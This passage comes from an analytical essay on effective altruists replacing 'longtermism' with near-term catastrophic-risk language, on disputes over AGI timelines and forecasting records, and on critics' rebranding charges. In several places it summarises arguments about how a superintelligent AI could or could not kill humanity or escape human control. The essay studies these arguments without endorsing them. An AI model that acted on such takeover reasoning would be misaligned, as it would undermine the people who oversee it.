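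Whatever the motive, Open Philanthropy was not retreating from the work. After the FTX collapse it demanded more from each grant, but it also decided to try to double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. The collapse itself was one reason. As a rule of thumb, Open Philanthropy assumes that the benefit of funding a field grows with the logarithm of the total amount spent:

benefit = k × log(total funding)

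extra benefit per dollar = k / total funding

where k is a constant. If the expected total falls by half, each further dollar does twice as much good. The loss of the Future Fund therefore gave Open Philanthropy a reason to spend more on the cause at the same time as it gave the cause's supporters a reason to avoid the word "longtermism".

### Barnes's complaint

Tom Barnes also noticed the new names, and listed them on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 November 2023 (Barnes 2023, *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*). He guessed that the change was "almost entirely" due to public relations worries. He was only mildly against it, and expected it to bring more people and money to work he supported. But he thought that persuading people to support a cause for one reason, while privately wanting their help for another, was "somewhat deceptive". He also found it disorienting that the movement had promoted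 MacAskill's book so heavily and then, a year later, almost disowned the word without saying why.

Part of his complaint was that the new term leaves out much of what longtermists care about. Suppose humanity avoids extinction but achieves only 1% of its potential. Preventing extinction would then have gained one percentage point, and turning that mediocre future into the best possible one would gain the other 99. On those figures, a longtermist should care a great deal about what kind of future people get, which a programme devoted to "catastrophic risks" might never address.

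He also worried about people who joined only because of the danger. If catastrophic risks deserved priority only for the sake of future generations, and longtermism turned out to be false, anyone trying to do the most good should move to another cause. Recruits who had never learned to compare causes would probably stay.

Vanessa, an AI safety researcher who is not a longtermist, objected to the phrase "PR concerns" because it implied that everyone doing the real work was a longtermist and that the talk of catastrophe was for outsiders. Barnes asked whether someone who gave longtermism no credence would do more good by donating to prevent catastrophes than to help animals or improve global health. If not, the new language would steer such people towards the wrong cause. Vanessa answered yes, and added that people who care mainly about their own family or country also have a reason to help,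 since a disaster that killed most of humanity would kill most of any group within it.

Barnes asked the right question, but Vanessa's "yes" is less certain than she made it sound, because Lifland's comparison of causes supports it only under some assumptions. Her own example is a better answer to the charge of deception. If people who aren't longtermists already work on AI safety, an advocate can sincerely appeal to others like them. But the example doesn't show what the people who chose the new names intended.

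Two of the people involved explained the change. Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, replied that its new cause area "really was not based on PR". The organisation advises donors with different values, and it wanted a heading that would suit both those who hoped to protect future generations and those who thought a catastrophe in the next few decades was likely enough to worry about for the sake of people alive today. It would still recommend charities that made sense only to longtermists. Townsend was speaking for his employer, but he also said he found longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see people moving away from it, so he was not defending a change he had wanted. Zabel replied that her reasons, too, were not mostly about public relations, and pointed to the draft she had shared in 2022.

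The wish to include more people is hard to separate from concern about reputation. If some potential donors disliked longtermism because of FTX, using a word they did not dislike could both include them and protect an organisation's reputation. Negative coverage of longtermism and effective altruism was easy to find. The Week's *What crypto’s collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* quoted commentators who described effective altruism as being in crisis, and *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, described longtermism as "publicly thrashed for its ties to FTX", though still well funded.

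David Moss of Rethink Priorities pointed out in reply to Barnes that nobody had directly tested whether the new language was better for public relations, and that such tests often gave surprising results. Anyone who had changed a name to improve their image was therefore guessing. Pilot studies by Rethink Priorities the following year suggested that the new language was better for this purpose.

### The fund that changed hands

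Reputation probably explains the most in the case of the Longtermism Fund. Giving What We Can had helped create the fund and wrote its public reports, and in 2023 it also began evaluating the fund for donors. To reduce this conflict of interest, it handed all its responsibilities for the fund to Longview. Townsend gave this as the reason for stepping back, and it is convincing, but it doesn't explain the new name, because Longview could have kept the old one.

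The founders had chosen that name because they expected longtermism to catch on. By late 2023 the word was associated with Bankman-Fried, whose fraud trial had just ended, and a fund meant for the general public had little reason to keep it. The change was not rushed, though. Giving What We Can still used the old name six weeks after FTX collapsed, when it announced the fund's first grants, totalling $175,000, in *Longtermism Fund* (2022), and again the following August in a second report, *Longtermism Fund* (2023).

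### How much of the old language survived?

The Long-Term Future Fund never changed its name in this period, and Giving What We Can kept recommending it alongside the Emerging Challenges Fund. Even after the Emerging Challenges Fund took its new name, Giving What We Can described that fund's purpose as "working to safeguard the long-term future of humanity". Open Philanthropy lists under global catastrophic risks a grant of about $349,000 for academic research on improving the world "especially across the long-run future", according to *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research*. Such research may have nothing to do with catastrophes in the next few decades.

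This continuity supports Barnes's suspicion that the labels had changed more than the motives. But it weakens his charge of deception, because the organisations had not hidden the older reason. On its retitled page about catastrophic risks, Giving What We Can says that the risks are "largest in scale" when readers consider future generations, and that people who give less weight to future generations might want to support something else. A funder would be deceiving people if it told them that the danger to the living was reason enough to donate while privately disagreeing, but nothing Zabel, Townsend or Berger wrote suggests that they disagreed.

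Zabel had the opposite concern about honesty. She felt uneasy about introducing people to effective altruism as a broad way of doing good when she expected and wanted them to end up working on existential risk. Another commenter under Barnes's post thought the new term, "global catastrophic risk", was an improvement on the near-term pitch of 2022. The commenter reasoned that advocates who warn people that they and everyone they know might die should care about any disaster that kills most of humanity, even if enough people survive to rebuild. "Global catastrophic risk" includes such disasters, which "existential risk" usually excludes.

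### Names since 2023

Longview moved further from its original description. An edit to the EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy* page replaced "longtermist grantmaking organization" with "philanthropic advisory for major donors". By 2025, Giving What We Can's page for Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* referred to "global security risks from emerging technologies".

In 2026 Longview announced that it was closing the renamed fund, which had not become a second GiveWell. The fund had granted a little over $3.5 million from more than 2,000 donors in four years. Longview explained that a public fund takes sustained attention and that it was better at advising major donors. In the closing notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, it said it had started the fund so that any donor could support work on extreme risks from emerging technologies. Townsend and colleagues had announced in 2022 that the fund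 also aimed to promote "key longtermist ideas", but Longview did not mention this aim in the notice.

In 2025 Open Philanthropy also renamed its AI programme, from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". This time it openly gave its image as a reason, saying that some people had wrongly thought it opposed AI development in general. It also wanted room to fund ways of getting more good out of AI. Its view of the danger had not changed, and it still found human extinction through loss of control "scarily plausible". It did not cite timelines as a reason for the new name. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

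In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill had co-founded, announced that it would focus on helping the arrival of AGI go well. This centred its work on a particular technology instead of a moral theory.

MacAskill continued to defend longtermism. In a series of essays in 2025, he argued that improving the future humanity will have if it survives could matter even more than making survival more likely, which is close to Barnes's earlier point about the 1% and 99%. He had warned Alexander in 2022 that people recruited only to prevent extinction might overlook this. Some funders did not overlook it, since Open Philanthropy listed "better futures" among the things its renamed AI programme might support.

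By 2026, Giving What We Can's website menu listed three cause areas: global health, animal welfare and "Existential Risk", which had the line "Protect future generations" beneath it.

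## Were short timelines speculative?

The people who renamed their programmes believed that AI could endanger many people now alive, perhaps quite soon. Their critics considered this speculative. They argued that AI researchers had been promising human-level machines since the 1950s, that there was no accepted way to predict when such machines would arrive, and that even a highly intelligent machine would need time to change the world. Both sides have since made enough predictions with specific dates to check their accuracy.

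### Sixty years of failed predictions

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, collected failed predictions about AI. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, declared in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. A year later Claude Shannon, who invented information theory, expected something close to the robots of science fiction in 10 or 15 years. Governments and companies funded research while they believed such forecasts, then cut funding in the 1970s and again at the end of the 1980s. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications. In 2019, Elon Musk promised that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars within a year.

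Mitchell, a computer scientist, blamed these forecasts on several mistakes about intelligence. One is what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, the belief that any improvement in a program is progress along a single path to general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. People had greeted the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3 as steps towards general intelligence.

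Another mistake is to judge how hard a task is to automate by how hard people find it. Chess and complex mathematics take people great effort, but engineers have had more trouble automating things people do without thinking, such as making sense of a scene, holding a conversation or walking down a crowded pavement.

Mitchell also distrusted test scores. By 2021 programs had outscored people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", and the press reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only a narrow version of the skill, and a program could often do well by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions.

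Mitchell's argument applies directly to Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT. Someone who accepts the monkey analogy can say that holding a conversation was a more impressive feat but not a step toward general intelligence. But Mitchell had listed conversation among the hardest things for machines, so by her standard ChatGPT was a more significant achievement than a chess program. Later successes in mathematics are weaker evidence against her, because she had already said that difficult mathematics was comparatively easy to automate.

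### Physical limits and slow adoption

Other critics assumed for the sake of argument that someone would build a superintelligent AI, and asked how it could kill everyone. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), published in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, though not impossible.

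They reasoned that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips. A superintelligence that killed them would cut off its own supplies unless mines, ships, chip factories and power stations could already run without human labour. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, so automating all of these would take a long time. Each large step towards that automation, or towards autonomous weapons of mass destruction, would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene.

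The checkpoints would give people a warning, but stopping at one might mean giving up profits or a military advantage, and Richards and colleagues don't show that anyone would do so. Their account also makes the dependence on people temporary, since they accept that a superintelligence might no longer need humans in a fully automated economy. One of their examples works against them. To show that intelligence is not what makes a species deadly, they point out that spreading plants probably helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian by changing the atmosphere. The plants did this without hunting or intending harm, which is roughly how some researchers fear AI could kill people.

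Richards and colleagues also compared AI to an asteroid strike, a risk that could end humanity but gets little funding because it is so unlikely. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large impact from thousands of small ones, but nobody has comparable data for AI. The comparison assumes the risk from AI is low, which is the point in dispute.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest case for slow adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that its large economic and social effects would take decades. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then have to build products with it, and people have to adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. Narayanan's slides based on the essay, also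 titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. The language model came first, then code editors that use it, then individuals making simple apps for themselves. Each stage can only move so fast, so a better model in the laboratory need not mean faster change outside it.

This is a strong argument against predictions of sudden economic growth or mass unemployment, but it is less reassuring about catastrophe. Slow adoption would prevent an AI takeover only if a dangerous system could do little harm until many firms and governments had started using it, and the scenarios that worry MIRI can begin inside a single AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can keep control of advanced AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies, and that "superintelligence" as people usually imagine it is incoherent. The date of AGI matters much less if they are right about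 control, but otherwise slow adoption gives little protection.

### Can anyone estimate the probability?

A year earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had argued that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with similar past cases (as a car insurer does), a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement. Human extinction by AI has no similar past cases, and nobody has a theory of technological progress and government that would give its probability.

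That leaves judgement, which varies widely between people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

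Narayanan and Kapoor then argued that a good record on ordinary questions can't show which of these people to believe. Suppose that forecaster F always gives the true probability, and that forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. G will exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, F and G differ on only 1% of questions, and G's average score is worse by just

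ε³ / 3 = 0.01³ / 3 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷

where ε is G's minimum forecast. The variance of the scores is about 0.1, so luck hides this gap until the number of forecasts reaches roughly

0.1 / (3 × 10⁻⁷)² ≈ 10¹²

The calculation requires a trillion forecasts, which nobody will ever make, but it assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck affects both equally and cancels out, so the number needed falls below 100,000. It falls to about 800 if every question also concerns an event with a true probability under 1%. That is still a lot of questions about rare events, and none of those events would be much like human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a forecaster's record is little help in judging a forecast of extinction, but they exaggerate how hard it is to detect someone who overestimates small risks.

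Narayanan and Kapoor were much less critical of forecasts for AI milestones, because people can check those and learn who forecasts well. They objected instead to how the milestones were defined. On Metaculus, forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it hardly mattered, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which was too easy a test.

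*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, also has as its main point that forecasts can be checked. It argues that when people state their beliefs as probabilities, everyone can see who has been accurate about AI progress. One reader of the original essay objected instead that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, let alone that it is likely to make matters worse, as they claimed. They had argued in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the government to limit people's freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, but it gives no reason to think that the risk is low.

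### Long timelines are forecasts too

Someone who plans as though AGI were fifty years away is relying on a prediction just as much as someone who plans for 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their own view was a prediction. They considered slow change over decades the median outcome, but gave no probabilities and said they could not be certain of it.

The failures that Mitchell collected are good evidence against confident short timelines, but they don't justify ruling out AGI within a decade. A rough way to see this is Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for events that have never happened. After n years of trying without success, it puts the chance of success within the next m years at

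m / (n + m + 1)

AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop in 1956. In 2021, after 65 years without AGI, the formula gave 10 / 76, or about 13%, for the next ten years. The formula ignores everything people know about AI, and its answer changes if the count starts in a different year, so 13% is only a starting point. Still, someone who had learned nothing from GPT-3 and counted every past disappointment would have had no good reason to treat the chance of AGI by 2031 as negligible.

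People arguing about timelines often confuse "AGI cannot be ruled out within a decade" with "AGI is probable within a decade". The first claim is true unless there is a strong argument that AGI so soon is almost impossible. The second requires evidence that the missing capabilities will probably be developed in time. Nanda's 1% chance of extinction needed only the first kind of claim, but Bengio's 95% interval needed much more evidence.

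Toby Ord's July 2026 forecast shows how compatible the two sides can be. His median was 2038 for transformative AI, by which he meant AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that had at least doubled the pace of scientific progress. His 80% interval ran from about three years to more than a century. These figures imply about a 10% chance of transformative AI by mid-2029, and a better than even chance that it was more than ten years away.

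Ord thought "we don't know" was a better summary than any single year, but he warned politicians that this didn't let them pick whichever date they liked. He compared them to the leaders of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should start building defences against the lava in case it comes later. Ord worried that some of his friends and colleagues were overconfident about short timelines, but he thought governments were making the bigger mistake by giving short timelines too little attention.

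### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, arranged one of the clearest tests of how well people could predict AI progress. In August 2021 his research group offered prizes for forecasts of the best score that any AI would achieve on four benchmarks, the standard tests of the field. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that his group had created. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with what happened:

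| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Understanding video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images that someone has altered to cause mistakes | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

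The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and were not chosen for expertise in AI. Steinhardt thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. In 2021, when the best MATH score was 6.9%, he had been surprised that the forecasters expected a score above 50% by 2025. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any existing model.

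The MATH result depended on a single system, Minerva, which scored 50.3% and which Google released on the day the forecasts came due. The previous best was about 7%, so if the deadline had fallen a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. The gap between their forecast of 12.7% and the result of 50.3% therefore exaggerates how badly they judged the general pace of progress. But good forecasters should have allowed for a sudden jump, and these forecasters gave it almost no chance. Another group, whom Steinhardt paid separately because of their good record and interest in AI, had thought a score of about 50% would be fairly high even for 2026.

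The last row of the table supports Mitchell's warning that AI systems were brittle and made strange mistakes when their inputs differed from their training data. That row covers resistance to deliberately misleading images, the one area where progress was slower than the forecasters expected.

A year later, people who followed AI closely were forecasting much better. Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the best score on MATH had reached 69.6%, slightly below his own median forecast. The volunteers on Metaculus did about as well as he did overall, though their median forecast for MATH was a little too high, at about 76% (*What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*). The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had been slower to adjust. In its first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024, and a model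 passed that mark in 2023. They raised their forecasts after hearing about Minerva.

According to Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the same superforecasters gave an AI system only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One achieved that score in July 2025. These misses matter for the argument about extinction because Narayanan and Kapoor had said that anyone who trusted either group's figures should prefer the superforecasters', since specialists usually forecast worse than trained generalists. The specialists forecast AI benchmark results more accurately. That doesn't show that they are better at predicting extinction, but it removes a reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimate of the risk.

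### How well did people with short timelines do?

People who expect fast progress will score well whenever most others expect too little, so a fairer test is whether people with short timelines also predict too much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom heard about the survey through a newsletter and social media. Half expected HLMI, the milestone in AI Impacts' surveys, by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The first four rows cover open-ended machine-learning problems, programming, cybersecurity and ordinary computer tasks. In the first row, a score of 1 matches a human expert.

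| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

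The respondents overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks. They predicted two almost exactly. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, though, because OpenAI's new o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. They badly underestimated how much money the companies would make and expected the public to worry about AI far more than it did.

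Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found no significant difference in accuracy. People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently. Epoch AI gave the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI by about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and expected it to take several decades. They differed mainly in how much they trusted benchmarks as a measure of progress towards AGI, which is the same question Mitchell raised.

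Longer-range predictions of rapid progress have a mixed record. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2008 that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s. Those years are nearly over, and no system is generally accepted as having done so. Daniel Kokotajlo did better with a 2021 scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well, though the assessment he cites appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people share Kokotajlo's concerns. In mid-January 2026, a writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted the length of software task that AI could complete by the end of the year. The writer reported in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the forecast already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

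### Where the disagreement stood in late 2026

The software forecast on Planned Obsolescence used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Williams wrote in November 2026 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Those rates amount to roughly threefold and elevenfold growth per year.

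This is strong evidence that AI is improving quickly at software, but a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. A model that fails half the time is of limited use for work that nobody checks. METR said in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours. Ord pointed out that even if the trend continued perfectly, nobody knows what task length would correspond to AGI. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, also warned against extrapolating such graphs, citing an analysis by the technology writer Ramez Naam.

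Models had also outgrown many of the older tests. In May 2026 a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page said goodbye to the classic reasoning benchmarks. It advised that a new test could no longer consist of questions that are at once short, text-only, easy to mark and answered better by human experts than by AI. Ord said that reasoning models improved fastest in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, which lets a model in training attempt a problem repeatedly and learn from the attempts that succeed. He said an AI learning to run a café in the same way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

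The achievements in mathematics were nevertheless extraordinary. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He adds that others had independently verified it. Ord had argued that summer that mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking and invent new branches of the subject, and that AI had not shown it could do either. He did not claim that AI never would, but he warned against assuming that the latest ability it has gained is the last one that matters. He noted that calculators had once taken over about half of a mathematician's work without bringing AGI any closer.

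By then, many sceptics had stopped disputing the pace of technical progress. Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* accepts that those who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right, and says this makes it more puzzling that economic growth, employment and daily life have changed so little. The revenue figures in Epoch AI's survey are one sign of real economic use, but a company can earn billions without transforming the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) insists that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. *Lab vs. Life*, which examines their assumptions, notes that what counts as a slow timeline has changed since ChatGPT.

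Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a conference of machine-learning researchers in July that he still held the "normal technology" view. He made an exception for some future break in the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. By November there was some evidence on this. According to Williams, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This is the kind of change that Narayanan had said could overturn his framework, though it is far short of the explosive growth that some people expect from recursive self-improvement, and Ord thought that such progress could level off as the remaining problems became harder.

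Experts still disagreed widely about dates. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert on its panel expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Its definition was demanding, requiring AI to beat a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so someone who held both median views would see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, has a median of about 2031, roughly twenty years earlier than the panel's. Ord's 2038 falls between the two, though he was forecasting transformative AI.

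Williams, who considers himself a sceptic, argued that none of the objections he knew of was decisive. The best of them showed at most that AI would improve more slowly, become less powerful or take longer to change the world than its most excited observers expect. He concluded that sceptics had to admit those observers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in public decisions. His conclusion seems right about when AGI might arrive. Long timelines were a reasonable view in 2021 and still are, but people who dismissed AGI within ten or twenty years as too far-fetched to discuss were overconfident.

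Evidence that extinction would follow is much harder to find. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, and Hinton called the figure "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Prospect objected that journalists had accepted such claims because of who made them. Better scores in mathematics and programming make it more likely that someone will soon build a dangerous system, but they don't show whether people would lose control of it. The organisers of the 2022 tournament tried to narrow the disagreement on that question by paying participants to persuade one another. After months of argument, few had changed their minds, and the median AI expert still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did.

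## Was the near-term language a rebranding?

Some critics paid less attention to the forecasts than to the people making them. They saw a wealthy movement that had promoted longtermism until FTX collapsed, and that was soon presenting much the same cause as an urgent danger to everyone alive. The suspicion that this was a rebranding combines three claims:

- Continuity: the same people and funders kept the same aims under a new name.
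- Insincerity: they called the risk near-term because it sounded better, without believing it.
- Diversion: their warnings drew attention, money and regulation away from harm that AI was already doing.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. A funder can keep its staff and goals after honestly changing its mind about when AGI will arrive, and people who sincerely fear extinction can still crowd out other causes.

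### What the critics objected to

Émile Torres, who had once been a visiting scholar at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, attacked longtermism in 2021 in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. The essay begins with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to such research, who had said that climate change would not be an existential risk without runaway warming. Torres blamed this on the way longtermists count. Greaves and MacAskill had considered a future of 10¹⁴ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth

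10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶ lives

Torres imagined two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that reduces the risk by this tiny amount. Under the theory, the two are equally good. Torres thought that anyone who accepted this had a "moral excuse" to play down every disaster short of extinction, including those that climate change will bring to poor countries.

The media scholar Karpf made a similar complaint in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* (2022), three months before ChatGPT appeared. He wrote that a focus on existential risk "serves as cover for ignoring non-existential risks" such as racism and inequality. He proposed giving future generations less moral weight the further away they are. But he accepted that society should guard against existential risks, and he thought AGI was nowhere close and might never exist. Someone who weighted future generations as he proposed but expected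 AGI in ten years would still have good reason to worry, so part of his disagreement with longtermists was about when AGI would arrive.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary objects to effective altruists adding up wellbeing from an impartial "point of view of the universe". She thinks that to recognise an injustice, people need to know the history of those who suffer it and of the institutions that keep it going, which a sum of wellbeing leaves out. Her objection applies as much to calculations about people alive today as to calculations about the unborn, so replacing longtermism with Lifland's cost per present life saved would not satisfy her. In the spring of 2023 she also warned that longtermism was still rich and well placed "to repair its reputation", and Barnes compiled his list of new names that November.

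In 2024, Gebru and Torres extended the criticism beyond longtermism. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to DAIR's summary of the argument, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the drive to build AGI rests on values that go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They add that the people building AGI use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". If they are right, dropping the word "longtermism" changes little, because longtermism is only one of the seven movements.

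AI safety researchers called this unfair. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), a survey of both sides' complaints, reports their reply that the acronym lumps together separate ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe. The reply is right about the danger itself, but the history still helps explain why a fairly small group became so influential.

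Other critics had little interest in the philosophy and wanted to talk about the people AI was already harming. The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a critical paper on language models co-written by Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She also thought the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, and Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Two months later, after Hinton's warnings, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute asked people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". In June, Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*,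 a published reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

That August, Emily Bender, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and Alex Hanna published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in Scientific American. They listed wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and said these were the real threat, not an imagined power to wipe out humanity.

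For years, "near-term" had been the usual name for these critics' subject, but once safety advocates were also describing a near-term danger, the word no longer distinguished the two concerns. Critics in 2023 mostly wrote of "present", "actual" or "real" harms. "Present" does distinguish them, since wrongful arrests have already happened and an AI takeover has not. Bristow and colleagues think "near-term" was never a good name, because it suggests that bias will soon pass and that the people who work on it are short-sighted. They also think "long-term" flattered those who used it.

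### The same people and the same money?

For the organisations at the centre of AI safety, the continuity claim is largely true. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, describes a community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. It examines four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. To show how these fit together, it follows an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads safety papers in the evenings. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual world outside universities, and who may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

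Ahmed and colleagues say that grants from the longtermist FTX Future Fund strengthened this community in 2022, and that within a year policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic were turning to it for solutions. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* reports that the fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised. Longview later gave the Longtermism Fund a new name.

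Critics were especially concerned about access to government. Bristow and colleagues record complaints that AI safety's supporters had put sympathetic people into influential positions, and that some political advisers had serious conflicts of interest. This could distort policy even if every adviser were honest, because politicians will probably give more weight to worries they hear every day than to those they hear twice a year.

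The organisations admitted that their near-term warnings continued their earlier long-term concerns, so that continuity is a weak basis for accusing them of rebranding. There was also much less continuity among people further from these organisations. Neither Hinton nor Bengio came to the subject through effective altruism, and many who signed the pause letter did not share its organiser's main fear.

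The best evidence on the signatories comes from *Why They're Worried* (2023). Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about", as one of them put it. They worried about misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, concentrated power, and what some called AI colonialism. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

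The sample is small and self-selected, the paper was a class project without peer review, and people who believed in the apocalypse may have been less willing to talk to students. Even so, the paper is good evidence against treating the signatures as a sign of longtermism or as support for the view that extinction is near. Some of the signatories shared the critics' concerns, yet their names lent credibility to a letter that the critics thought ignored those concerns. Struckman and Kupiec say expert signatures helped make the letter famous.

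### A changed belief or a changed message?

People who change their beliefs leave different evidence from people who change only what they say. The table applies this to the effective altruists who adopted the near-term language.

| Evidence | If only the message changed | If beliefs changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Expected dates stay the same | Expected dates move earlier | Cotra's median moved from about 2050 to about 2040 in August 2022 |
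| Private discussion | Colleagues give each other different reasons from those they give the public | The reasons match | Zabel gave colleagues her reasons in July 2022 and published them with light edits in 2023 |
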